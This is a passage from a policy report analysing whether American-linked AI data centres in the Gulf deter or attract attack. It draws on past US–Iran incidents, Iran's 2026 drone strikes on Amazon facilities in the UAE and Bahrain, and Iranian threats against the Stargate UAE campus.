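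Iran may have understood that killing Americans would provoke a stronger response than destroying a drone. Amir Ali Hajizadeh, an Iranian commander, said that a crewed American patrol aircraft with 35 people aboard was flying close to the drone and that Iran chose not to fire at it. Trump publicly called this wise. Iran had good reason to advertise its restraint once the danger had passed, so the claim is weak evidence of what its commanders thought when they fired.

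The attack on Saudi oil installations three months later did much more economic damage. On 14 September 2019 drones and cruise missiles hit the processing plant at Abqaiq and the Khurais oil field. They stopped production of 5.7 million barrels a day, about half of Saudi output and more than 5 per cent of the world's supply. Nobody is known to have died. The price of oil rose by almost 15 per cent on the next trading day, the largest one-day rise in decades. The Houthis, a Yemeni movement backed by Iran, claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran.

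Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, called the attack on Saudi oil facilities an act of war, and Trump wrote that the United States was "locked and loaded". Trump then pointed out that the attack was on Saudi Arabia, not the United States. Washington imposed sanctions on Iran's central bank and sent air defences, fighter aircraft and about 3,000 troops to Saudi Arabia, but did not strike Iran. Saudi Arabia was a US partner but not a treaty ally. It also had large oil stocks and restored its production within weeks, so neither government was under lasting economic pressure to retaliate.

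America responded differently the following winter. On 27 December 2019 rockets hit a base near Kirkuk in Iraq and killed an American civilian, an interpreter working for a contractor. Two days later American aircraft attacked Kataib Hezbollah, which Washington held responsible, and killed about 25 of its fighters. A crowd of the militia's supporters then broke into the grounds of the American embassy in Baghdad. On 3 January 2020 an American drone killed Qassem Soleimani, the most powerful general in Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Iran warned the Iraqi government and then fired ballistic missiles at American troops in Iraq. The missiles killed nobody but left more than 100 soldiers with brain injuries, and Trump did not retaliate.

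Within about six months, Trump declined to bomb Iran over the loss of a $130 million drone or half of Saudi Arabia's oil output, but he responded with strikes when a rocket attack at Kirkuk killed one American. Those strikes began an escalation that led to the killing of Iran's leading general, Qassem Soleimani. Trump had other reasons for killing him, since the US embassy had come under attack and his officials said that Soleimani was planning more killings. The American killed at Kirkuk was a civilian, so the death of an American technician in a data centre might matter almost as much as a soldier's.

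### Two tankers

Attacks on economic assets have occasionally brought a military response even when nobody was killed. During the Iran–Iraq war, Iran attacked ships that traded with Kuwait, and in 1987 the United States agreed to register 11 Kuwaiti tankers as American ships and escort them. On 15 October an Iranian missile hit the *Sungari*, an American-owned tanker under the Liberian flag, off Kuwait. The United States did not retaliate. The next day another missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, one of the Kuwaiti tankers now under the American flag, and wounded 18 people. On 19 October American warships destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf, after giving the men aboard 20 minutes to leave.

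The injuries on the second ship and the timing, with two attacks in two days, may explain part of the difference. But Washington said it stayed out of the first case because the *Sungari* did not carry the American flag. It had publicly promised to protect ships that did, and that promise seems to have mattered more than who owned the ship. The promise did not deter Iran from firing at the *Sea Isle City*, but it did oblige the United States to respond. An American company's data centre on foreign soil is more like the *Sungari*, unless the American government makes a similar promise about it.

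### What a nearly empty building can expect

In all of these cases the patron could choose from a range of responses. The earlier calculation used a single figure for the rival's losses from a response, which is too simple once the asset is a machine. Suppose the rival gains 10 by destroying a data centre, loses 4 from a limited reply such as sanctions or a strike on the launch site, and loses 100 from a war with the patron. If the rival expects the limited reply and no chance of war, it has a net gain of 6 from attacking. It is better off not attacking only if the chance of war is above about 6 per cent. A patron can therefore respond every time and still not deter the next attack.

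Deaths seem to be one of the main things that make a larger response more likely, and an attacker has some control over how many it causes. It cannot overrun a garrison without killing soldiers, but it can hit a data centre at night, or send a warning first as Iran did in January 2020. It still risks killing people by mistake, because a missile meant for a cooling plant can hit a control room. That risk would be greater during construction, when thousands of people are working on the site. In the Gulf most of them would be South Asian labourers, whose deaths would probably affect American opinion much less than the deaths of Americans.

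A patron may also respond to protect its remaining assets, even if no one was killed. Most of Lin-Greenberg's players wanted to prevent the next attack, whichever type of aircraft they had lost. He expects that repeated drone losses could bring a harsher response, especially if they began to limit what the owner's forces could do. If an attacker destroyed one American data centre and had a dozen others within range, or if the destroyed chips were doing work that the American government depended on, Washington would have a reason to respond even without any deaths. Abqaiq suggests that this reason is weaker when the host owns the asset and can repair it in a few weeks.

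No published experiment appears to have tested how officers or voters would respond to an attack on a data centre. The closest work is Lin-Greenberg's drone comparison and research presented at the Cambridge meeting on how Americans would react to a Russian cyberattack on a security partner. A better test would describe the same strike to all participants and vary whether staff died, whether the staff were the patron's citizens, and whether a treaty covered the host. Without such a test, the most direct evidence comes from Iran's 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf.

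## Iran's attacks on American bases and Amazon data centres in the Gulf, 2025 and 2026

Qatar hosts Al Udeid, the largest American base in the Middle East, where about 10,000 troops normally serve. Hosting the base did not prevent two states from attacking Qatar within three months of each other in 2025.

On 22 June 2025 American bombers hit Iranian nuclear sites, joining a war that Israel had started nine days earlier. The next evening Iran fired 14 missiles at Al Udeid. Iranian officials said they had matched the number of heavy bombs the United States had dropped. Iran had given advance notice, and the Americans had already flown most of their aircraft out. Air defences shot down 13 of the missiles. The other hit a dome housing communications equipment, and nobody was hurt. President Trump thanked Iran for the early notice and announced a ceasefire a few hours later.

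Iran had attacked America's main base in the region and suffered no reprisal. As in January 2020, it made retaliation less likely by giving the Americans time to get out of the way. Qatar had taken no part in the American bombing of Iran. The base did not protect Qatar that day and was the reason Iran fired at its territory.

On 9 September 2025 Israeli aircraft fired missiles at a building in Doha, the Qatari capital, where Hamas leaders had gathered to discuss an American ceasefire proposal for Gaza. The strike killed five members of Hamas and a Qatari security officer. Al Udeid, the American base some 30 kilometres from Doha, was not built to restrain Israel, itself an American partner. But Gulf governments could see that the base did not oblige Washington to protect Qatar from every attacker. Trump said he was unhappy about the attack but did not punish Israel. Eight days later Saudi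 Arabia signed a mutual defence agreement with Pakistan, though the two had been discussing one for some time.

On 29 September, Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, telephoned his Qatari counterpart from the White House to apologise, and Trump signed an executive order on Qatar's security. Under the order, the United States regards any armed attack on Qatar's territory, sovereignty or critical infrastructure as a threat to its own peace and security. Critical infrastructure could plausibly include a data centre. The United States promises to respond with "all lawful and appropriate measures", which may be diplomatic, economic or, if necessary, military. This leaves the choice of response as open as the Korean treaty does. Unlike the treaty, the order never went to the Senate, and a later president can revoke it with a signature. It binds the United States only to the extent that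 a president is reluctant to break a public promise.

### What Washington had promised the other hosts

Amazon's data centres were in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which had weaker texts to rely on.

| Host | Main American presence | American commitment by early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | Al Udeid air base | Executive order of September 2025, promising measures that may include force |
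| Bahrain | Headquarters of the Navy's Fifth Fleet | Agreement of 2023 to meet at once after an attack and decide on a response |
| Saudi Arabia | Prince Sultan air base | Strategic defence agreement of November 2025, without a mutual defence clause |
| Kuwait | Several Army and Air Force bases | Defence cooperation agreement dating from 1991 |
| UAE | Al Dhafra air base | Defence cooperation agreement, and the title of "major defence partner" since 2024 |

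Washington has also named Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar "major non-NATO allies", and Trump announced the same title for Saudi Arabia in November 2025. The title makes it easier to buy American weapons but carries no promise of defence. In this report's terms, all five hosts were partners, not treaty allies. Of the two countries with Amazon data centres, Bahrain had the firmer agreement with Washington, but it only obliged the Americans to hold a meeting.

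### The war reaches the data centres

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the attack killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and several senior officials. Iran fired back at the UAE and other neighbours, aiming at American military bases but also at airports, hotels and oil and gas installations.

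Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, rents out computing power and storage from clusters of data centres called regions. Each region contains several zones, separate sites with their own power and cooling, so that customers can carry on if one zone fails. The UAE region had three zones, but Iran's strikes did more damage than this design could handle.

Notices on Amazon's public status page (AWS, 2026) show that its Gulf data centres failed on both 1 and 2 March local time, although most press accounts date all the damage to 1 March. Objects struck the first UAE zone at about 4.30 p.m. local time (4.30 a.m. Pacific) on Sunday 1 March, causing sparks and a fire, and the fire brigade cut the power. The second UAE zone and one zone in Bahrain failed within about three minutes of each other the next morning, at roughly 10 a.m. in the UAE and 9 a.m. in Bahrain, when it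 was still Sunday evening on the American west coast. The notices record when Amazon saw its systems failing, so the drones may have arrived slightly earlier. But they rule out the statement in *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, that drones hit both UAE sites before sunrise on the Sunday.

For a day and a half, Amazon mentioned only "objects" and a "localized power issue". It then confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a drone strike near a third, in Bahrain, had damaged it. The strikes damaged the structures and the power supply, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Amazon did not say whether any employees were injured.

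About 60 of Amazon's services faltered across the region. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the customers affected included three large UAE banks, the payment firms Hubpay and Alaan, and Careem, a taxi and delivery company. Amazon's main storage service can survive the loss of one zone, but in the UAE it had lost two. Amazon told customers to move their work to data centres in the United States, Europe or Asia.

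Amazon's estimates of the damage grew steadily worse.

| Date of notice | UAE region | Bahrain region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Two of three zones badly impaired; repairs to take at least a day | One zone without power; repairs to take at least a day |
| 30 April | Unable to support customers reliably; restoration to take several months | Unavailable; restoration to take several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in the first zone lost for good; work continues on the other two | Data held only in this region lost for good; next update in early 2027 |

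The notice of 15 September describes all three UAE zones as affected, although the third had been working normally in March. Amazon gave no reason for the change. By then, most customers had moved out or restored their data from backups. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first drone attack, Amazon's log still showed both regions as disrupted and carried no newer notice for either. The company had replaced some data for its customers elsewhere.

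### Bahrain in April and July

Amazon lost a second zone in Bahrain in April, and the whole region went offline. The Tech Portal's *AWS cloud operations in Bahrain reportedly disrupted after Iran-linked strike* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*, described a fire at a site in Hamala where Batelco, Bahrain's largest telecommunications company, supports some of Amazon's operations. Bahraini officials first announced damage from an external attack without naming the company. The Hamala site is probably the zone that Amazon lost, but in its notices Amazon reported only that a second zone failed in April and that the conflict had damaged the region.

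The only evidence for the third attack is Iran's own claim. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards, the military force that controls most of its missiles, said they had destroyed the Amazon site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. According to Daily Pakistan's *Amazon Web Services' Cloud Infrastructure in Bahrain comes under Iranian Strikes* (2026), they called this retaliation for an American strike two days earlier on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant that Iran is building. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) reported no confirmation from Amazon or from American or Bahraini officials. Amazon's log has no entry for that day, and its September notice attributes the loss of the region to the damage of March and April.

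If the missiles did arrive, they hit a site that Amazon had declared unavailable nearly three months before, so they would have done little further harm to its customers. Iran could still show its public that it had answered the attack on Darkhovin by hitting an American company's property without killing American troops. That claim was useful to Iran whether or not the building still worked. Part of the added target value (A) in the earlier calculation therefore comes from who owns the site.

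### The war since April

Iran and the United States agreed a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. The memorandum soon broke down over the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the Gulf's oil is shipped. At the end of June they agreed to stop attacking each other and return to talks, according to RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. The exchanges over Darkhovin and Bahrain followed three weeks later.

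By the autumn the two sides were fighting intermittently and negotiating through Qatar and Pakistan. Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026) reported on 2 November that several days of talks with Qatari mediators had changed the proposals but produced no breakthrough. Trump told an interviewer that month that he leaned towards a new large campaign after the start of 2027 if there was no agreement (*יו"ר הפרלמנט האיראני*, from the Israeli outlet Arutz Sheva). On 1 December the American navy was blockading Iranian ports and escorting ships through the strait, where Iran said that tankers had struck mines (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026). An American F-16 crashed near the strait on 4 December, and Trump did not rule out that Iran had hit it (*Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*,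 from the Vietnamese outlet Tiền Phong). Iran's president said the same day that his country was ready to talk.

The hosts have remained within Iran's range throughout. In one exchange that autumn, American commanders said they had shot down two Iranian drones heading for Bahrain, and Trump claimed to have held off further strikes on Iran because his Gulf allies asked him to, according to The New Arab's *US says thwarted Iranian drone attack on Bahrain*. If his account is true, the hosts were trying to restrain their patron because they expected Iran to retaliate partly against them. Stalin, as a patron, had the opposite concern in 1949, when he worried about what an unrestrained host might do.

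The New Arab also reported that Qatar had signed a mutual defence pact with Turkey, just over a year after Trump's executive order. Qatar would have had less need for the pact if it had thought the American assurance sufficient, although Turkey already had troops there and a small, rich state has reasons to seek several protectors.

### Whether Iran meant to hit them

Iranian statements are hard to reconcile with Amazon's notices. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn 2026) quotes the Fars news agency, which is close to the Revolutionary Guards, as saying that the Guards hit the Bahrain site deliberately "to identify the role of these centers" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. According to Tom's Hardware, the Guards' reason was that Amazon ran workloads there for the American military. But Iran did not hit the Bahrain site directly in March. Amazon attributed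 the damage there to a nearby drone strike, and RUSI attributes it to debris. The two buildings that drones struck directly were in the UAE, and the Fars statement was not about them.

Iran may have aimed at the Bahrain site and missed, or aimed at something else and claimed the damage as deliberate once it was reported. The Guards had a motive to present an embarrassing accidental hit on a civilian business as a successful strike on the enemy's intelligence system. Nobody outside Iran has published evidence that settles which of these happened.

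The evidence that Iran hit the data centres on purpose is stronger for the UAE. RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran aimed at the two there, because its fire on the Gulf had been fairly precise and its drones can easily hit a target that large. After the attacks, the Iranian news agency Tasnim published a list of what the Guards regarded as legitimate targets, including offices and infrastructure belonging to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others. According to Amazon's log, two separate sites failed about 17 hours apart, and it is hard to blame both failures on stray fire. However, Iran was firing at many targets in a small country, and a list published after the attacks is weak evidence of what Iran had intended.

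Iran's claim of military use is even harder to test. American forces do use Amazon's cloud. Kahn notes press reports that they used Claude, an Anthropic AI model running on AWS, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran. But neither customers nor Iran could see from outside which buildings run which work, and RUSI considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the buildings served the American or Israeli military. Sean Gorman, whose company works for the US Air Force, said that the Pentagon keeps its more sensitive cloud workloads inside the United States, though the strikes might have affected contractors' data and other non-operational material. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's claim.

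RUSI suggests three other possible motives. Iran may have wanted to damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest, and to hurt American technology companies whose shares support the American stock market. It may have wanted to learn about the sites' military use by watching what stopped working, which would explain the odd statement that it attacked the Bahrain site to identify its role. It may also have wanted to disrupt banking and shopping so that ordinary people felt the war. Each data centre also helps Iran in the way any new site worth defending would, because it gives Gulf states another place to protect with a limited stock of interceptor missiles.

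Iranian officials have also cited the data centres' possible military use as a legal argument for attacking them. The laws of war protect a data centre that serves only civilians. One that also serves the military can be a lawful target, but RUSI points out that the attacker must be able to tell military use from civilian use, and that the military gain must outweigh the harm to civilians, including lost data and failed payments. Iran could hardly have met the first condition. The Iranian news agency Mehr argues more simply in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* that a data centre serving both the economy and military aims no longer has the immunity of a civilian facility. If other governments come to accept this, an attacker will face less diplomatic backlash for the next strike, and the patron will find it harder to rally support for a response.

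Only a deliberate attack is evidence about A. If drones hit the UAE sites by accident, the damage was a hazard of building near a war. Iran's conduct afterwards is better evidence that it values these targets. It published lists of companies and, in July, boasted of destroying a site that was already out of service.

### What Washington did about it

Kahn, RUSI and Tom's Hardware report no American strike, sanction or threat in response to the March attacks on Amazon. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026), written six months later, reports none either. American forces were already bombing Iran when the first drone hit, so they may have destroyed the units that launched it without linking the two events. Such a response would have done little for deterrence, because Iran could not have told it apart from the rest of the campaign.

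The United States backed the movement of oil through the Gulf with forces and warnings. In 2026 its navy escorted ships through the Strait of Hormuz, as it had escorted Kuwaiti tankers in 1987, and Trump threatened to fire on Iranian vessels that tried to break the blockade. In July, by contrast, new export rules let American companies and the Emirati AI firm G42 bring advanced AI chips into the UAE without individual licences, the business news service EnterpriseAM reported. The rules made Gulf data centres more valuable but did not defend them.

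### A tripwire after the war has begun

A tripwire deters because the rival fears starting a war with the patron, so it no longer deters once the two are at war. On 1 March, Iran did not have to consider whether hitting an American company's property would bring in the United States, because American aircraft had been bombing Iran since the previous day.

The earlier calculation leads to the same conclusion. An asset makes its host safer only if the extra punishment that the rival expects, (q1 − q0) · C, is greater than A. Once the patron is at war, an armed response is certain with or without the asset, so q0 and q1 are both 1 and the extra punishment is zero. The condition then fails for any asset that the rival would gain anything by destroying, because the asset adds no deterrence but is still as valuable a target.

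This treats the patron's response as all or nothing, but a state at war can still fight harder. Deterrence then depends on the extra harm the patron would do because of the attack on the asset. Suppose the war does 100 units of harm to the rival whether or not it destroys the data centre, destroying it is worth 10 to the rival, and the rival sees a 30 per cent chance that the patron would add 20 in punishment. Only the added punishment affects the decision, and its expected value is 6, less than the 10 gained, so the rival is better off attacking. To prevent the attack, the patron would have to raise the chance above 50 per cent, or threaten a punishment above about 33 at the same chance.

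Patrons have sometimes deterred particular acts during a war or on the eve of one. In January 1991, a week before the American-led attack to free Kuwait, Secretary of State James Baker gave Iraq's foreign minister a letter from President George H. W. Bush warning of severe consequences if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons or destroyed Kuwait's oilfields. Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the coalition, but it set fire to more than 600 oil wells. The warning may have helped deter chemical attacks, though Iraq had other reasons for holding back, and it plainly failed to protect the wells. They are the closer parallel to a data centre, since they were economic assets that an army could destroy without killing many people, and Bush had named them in advance.

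The United States would have struggled to make such a threat credible to Iran in March 2026, because it had killed the supreme leader on the first weekend of the war. Threats of further punishment work best on a rival that still expects to keep something. Iranian leaders who believed that Washington meant to overthrow them had little reason to think that sparing a data centre would earn them milder treatment.

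The bases lost their protective effect in the same way. Markovic observes that the Gulf states Iran attacked hosted American bases. The base in Bahrain may well have discouraged Iran from attacking Bahrain in peacetime, but when the United States attacked Iran, it gave Iran a nearby American target, and Bahrain shared the consequences of a decision it had not made. Writers on alliances usually describe entrapment as the patron's problem, but here the host was drawn in, as some South Koreans fear they would be in a war over Taiwan.

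### Whether Iran would have attacked without a war

Amazon opened its Bahrain data centre region in 2019 and its UAE region in 2022. Both were within reach of Iranian drones for years before 2026. Iran did not attack them even in June 2025, when Israel and the United States were attacking it and it wanted to be seen to retaliate. Instead it struck an air base that the Americans had largely emptied, and it gave advance warning. If Iran had simply wanted to destroy American data centres, it had good opportunities to do so well before March 2026.

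The obvious explanation for the difference is that Iran's leaders wanted the 2025 war to end quickly, while in 2026 they were fighting for their survival and tried to hurt every government that was helping the United States. If so, Iran would most likely have left Amazon's buildings alone on 1 March had the United States not attacked it the day before. The later attacks fit this explanation too, because neither round began in a quiet period. The second Bahrain zone failed during the heaviest phase of the fighting, and Iran tied the July missiles to an American strike.

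Data centres may not be safe in peacetime, and if they are, the American connection may not be the reason. The 2019 attack on the Abqaiq oil plant came when Iran and the United States were not at war, and a rival that can hit an oil plant can also hit a data centre. Iran may have left Amazon's sites alone before 2026 because it cared less about cloud computing then. The years without an attack on them are as ambiguous as the years of peace in Berlin, because nobody has shown that Iran ever considered striking them and held back.

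The war also offers no comparison between a host with only an Amazon region and a host with American soldiers as well, because the Gulf states Iran fired at all had American bases. And it doesn't show how the United States would treat a strike on a data centre in a treaty ally's territory, which would also be an armed attack on a state it has promised in writing to help defend.

Amazon's data centres in the Gulf held the records and payment systems of banks and shops. Customers who had made copies could move much of this to Frankfurt or Singapore within days, which limited both what Iran could gain from an attack and how much reason the American government had to care. A campus full of scarce AI chips is harder to replace, so an attacker would have more to gain and the American government would have more reason to care. The Gulf strikes don't show which of these would increase more.

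The attacks show how vulnerable such buildings are. A few drones put two of the three UAE zones out of action, and a strike that missed still knocked out a third site in another country. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American research organisation, told the *Financial Times* that disabling some of the cooling units can take a data centre fully offline. Those units stand outside, so a drone can hit them without penetrating the building.

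Companies in the Gulf now act as though their data centres are targets. *Oracle opening more data centres in UAE and Saudi Arabia* (The National, 2026) reports that Oracle, which already runs cloud regions in both countries, is adding more but is reluctant to say where they all are, in case "bad actors" work it out. This caution is sensible, but a hidden data centre cannot deter an attack, any more than a secret nuclear depot could. Customers have also begun to ask for what Oracle's executive called a digital embassy, which lets a government or bank move its data to another country in an emergency while keeping it under its own law. This leaves less for an attacker to destroy, which also reduces the patron's stake in the building.

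Iran has continued to name these companies as enemies. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 potential targets, including G42 and American firms. In October Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, the speaker of Iran's parliament, announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" that would punish governments in the region for giving money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies. He was threatening the host governments because of the data centres themselves. G42 is building the largest of them in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirati government has considered spreading later phases of the campus across the country to make it harder for Iran to hit.

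## The Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the UAE and the United States announced a campus of AI data centres in Abu Dhabi. The plan was for a site of about 26 square kilometres that could draw 5 gigawatts of electric power, nearly as much as the 5.6 gigawatts that the UAE's four nuclear reactors together produce. The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing about $30 billion. Its first 200 megawatts were due to come online in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. Thubron's *Iran threatens to "annihilate" Stargate AI data center* (2026) cites an estimate that 200 megawatts could run roughly 100,000 Nvidia chips. The first phase would roughly double the capacity of all the data centres now operating in the Gulf states, which Al Majalla's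 *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* puts at more than 850 megawatts.

G42 leads the project and is building the first phase, which OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is to operate with Oracle. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president, controls G42. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are the other partners. The UAE provides land, energy and investment, and the American companies supply chips, models, cloud services and digital security.

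Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that Stargate UAE will have enough capacity to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, Soliman (2026) argues that Gulf data centres could also serve South Asia and East Africa, because Mumbai is only about 2,000 kilometres away. Few of these users would be American, so American voters might hardly notice if an attack cut off Emirati ministries and Indian customers.

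### What each side promised

In return for Nvidia chips and other advanced technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in the American data centres of Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. According to Al Majalla, it also promised to invest in, build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those on its own territory. The agreement accompanied a framework for $1.4 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States over ten years.

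The chips arrived slowly, partly because American officials worried about G42's past ties to China. The UAE was expected to receive 500,000 chips a year, according to reports in May 2025. That November the Commerce Department approved 35,000 processors for G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, enough for a 100-megawatt data centre in each country. Only a first batch had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026).

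The deal's published terms do not oblige the United States to defend the campus or the UAE. The American base at Al Dhafra and the UAE's status as a "major defence partner" both predate the deal.

### Whether the Gulf thought it was buying protection

No Emirati leader seems to have said publicly that the campus would bring American protection. Yousef al-Otaiba, the ambassador in Washington, told a conference in May 2026 that the UAE was "all in on American tech" and doubling down on it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Threatens to Bomb $30B Stargate AI Datacenter in the UAE*, Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, called the deal a milestone towards "US AI dominance" when the governments announced it. He described the UAE as an important strategic partner but did not mention defending it.

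The idea that Gulf rulers hoped for protection comes from analysts. Just Security reports only speculation that the rulers meant their investments to secure American support after the age of oil. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* states that they believed investing in American-led projects would shield them from geopolitical risks, but it quotes nobody who believed this.

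Joseph Farsakh of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, offers slightly better evidence in CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. He reports that senior advisers in Gulf royal courts now ask whether alignment with Washington made their countries safer or made them targets. They presumably once expected it to bring some security. But alignment also covers bases and arms purchases, so the question doesn't show what they expected from data centres in particular.

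Gulf governments would have wanted the campus even without any security benefit, because they expect oil income to decline and have cheap energy and large state funds to invest. No Emirati request for a defence guarantee in the same talks as the request for chips has come to light. Such a request would be much stronger evidence that the UAE saw the chips and its defence as connected.

If they did hope for protection, the financing did little to help. A patron that spends heavily on a base abroad shows that it cares about the place. But in many Gulf projects, Soliman explains, the host supplies the capital so that the large American cloud companies risk less of their own. Because the host bears most of the sunk cost, the spending shows how much it wants the Americans to come, but little about what they would do if someone attacked.

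### Threats with conditions attached

On 31 March 2026 the Revolutionary Guards warned that they would treat 18 companies in the Gulf as "legitimate targets" on suspicion of supporting American intelligence operations, Faye Simanjuntak wrote for the Asia Society. The list included at least four partners in Stargate UAE: Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42. G42 was one of only two non-American companies listed.

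Three days later Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a brigadier general in the Guards, threatened the campus itself in a video. He said that if Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iran's power plants, power plants, energy infrastructure and communications technology in Israel, and similar companies in the region with American shareholders, would face "complete and utter annihilation", according to IT Brief New Zealand. The video zoomed in on an apparently empty spot on Google's map of Abu Dhabi, then showed a night-vision image of the building site. The site's location, near Al Dhafra Air Base, had not been public, but two people later confirmed it to Reuters. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) judged the threat to be more than rhetoric because the Guards had already struck commercial data centres.

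Zolfaghari named something that Washington must not do if it wanted the campus to survive. He was using the campus as a hostage to deter Washington, the patron, whereas in tripwire theory the patron's asset deters the rival.

How well a hostage works depends on how much Washington would mind losing it. Suppose that bombing Iran's power plants is worth 10 to the United States, and that if the campus were destroyed, the UAE would lose 25 and the United States 5. Even if Iran were certain to destroy the campus in response, Washington would still gain 5 by bombing. It would leave the power plants alone only if it counted more than a fifth of the UAE's losses as its own.

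The UAE's hopes of protection depend on how much its patron values the campus. A patron that cares enough to fight for the campus also has a reason not to provoke an attack on it, while one that cares little will neither defend it nor avoid provoking an attack.

Later events give only hints about how much Washington cared. A ceasefire began on 8 April, before Trump had carried out his threat, but he had larger reasons for caution, since Iran could also have struck the Gulf's power stations and oil installations. The American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin plant in July came close to meeting the condition in the video, but Iran responded by claiming a hit on Amazon's disabled site in Bahrain. Nobody has reported a strike on the Abu Dhabi campus. Iranian commanders may have thought that an unfinished power plant did not count, or doubted that their missiles would get through. They may also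 have wanted to keep the threat for later, since they could no longer use it once they had destroyed the campus. The campus would have been a poor target in any case while most of its chips had yet to arrive, but it will be worth more to an attacker each year that construction continues.

In October Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, repeated and broadened the threat. He said Iran would attack cables, data centres and AI facilities across the region if the war escalated sharply again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Interfax's *В Иране заявили, что IT-инфраструктура США в регионе может стать мишенью* reports that he valued these assets at more than $2 trillion and said Iran had not yet added them to its target list. That last statement is hard to reconcile with the Guards'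 list of 18 companies, or with their claim in July to have destroyed Amazon's site.

Rezaei's $2 trillion valuation is also implausible. Soliman puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI capacity at $30 billion to $50 billion, so $2 trillion would buy 40 to 67 gigawatts. Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE together plan 8 to 10 gigawatts. Rezaei's figure is closer to the total that Gulf governments pledged to invest during Trump's 2025 tour, much of it inside the United States.

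Other Iranians were threatening the UAE itself. On 13 October, *From Neighbor to Target*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, described senior Iranian strategists calling for attacks on the UAE and on Dubai's airport. They had reasons to attack the UAE that were unrelated to its data centres.

At the end of November Rezaei told CNN that "the heart of the U.S. economy is now right under our feet" (Cook 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). He predicted a crisis worse than the one in 1929, but he named no site and did not say that anyone had ordered an attack (IBTimes UK, *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'*). About six analysts consulted by CNN disagreed and expected sustained strikes to seriously damage Gulf economies but leave the American economy largely unharmed (Știrile ProTV, *Iranul amenință centrele de date din Golf*). Jonathan Hjembo of the consultancy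 TeleGeography said that the global internet has weak points, but no single one whose loss would bring it down.

If these analysts are right, Rezaei's threat gives Washington little reason to avoid war. The threat should worry the UAE more than Washington, because the United States would also have little economic reason to fight over the campus.

### An ally's export status without a treaty

On 14 July 2026 the Commerce Department published a rule that moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, the export category of America's long-standing allies in Europe and Asia. G42 can now buy millions of AI chips without the security conditions attached to earlier shipments. The lapsed safeguards included limits on remote access from China to data centres in the UAE. The UAE can also buy other sensitive technology more easily, including some military items.

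The rule covers exports and contains no promise to defend the UAE, and Washington announced none alongside it. Just Security suggests that the administration wanted to revive stalled investments and reward a vocal supporter in the Iran war. It also points to a personal connection, since Sheikh Tahnoun had paid half a billion dollars for a share of a cryptocurrency firm that Trump's family set up with the family of Steve Witkoff, the president's Middle East envoy. A commitment that depends on one administration's preferences, or on one family's business, is a poor substitute for a treaty. Just Security expects the decision to be vulnerable if the leadership in Washington changes.

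They also doubt that the United States got much in return. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, mostly owned by American investors. As with the tanker *Sungari* in 1987, American ownership would not oblige Washington to respond to an attack unless Washington had publicly promised to. Zolfaghari had also threatened companies in the region for having American shareholders.

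### What the threats did to investment

Soliman, a senior fellow at the Middle East Institute in Washington, argues that Iran attacked data centres to frighten investors and failed. His reasons are that Gulf governments can invest state money over decades, their energy is among the cheapest in the world, and the region is close to users in Asia and Africa. Officials told him that data centre projects remained national priorities. Brookfield, a large Canadian investor, confirmed that its $20 billion data centre partnership in Qatar would go ahead.

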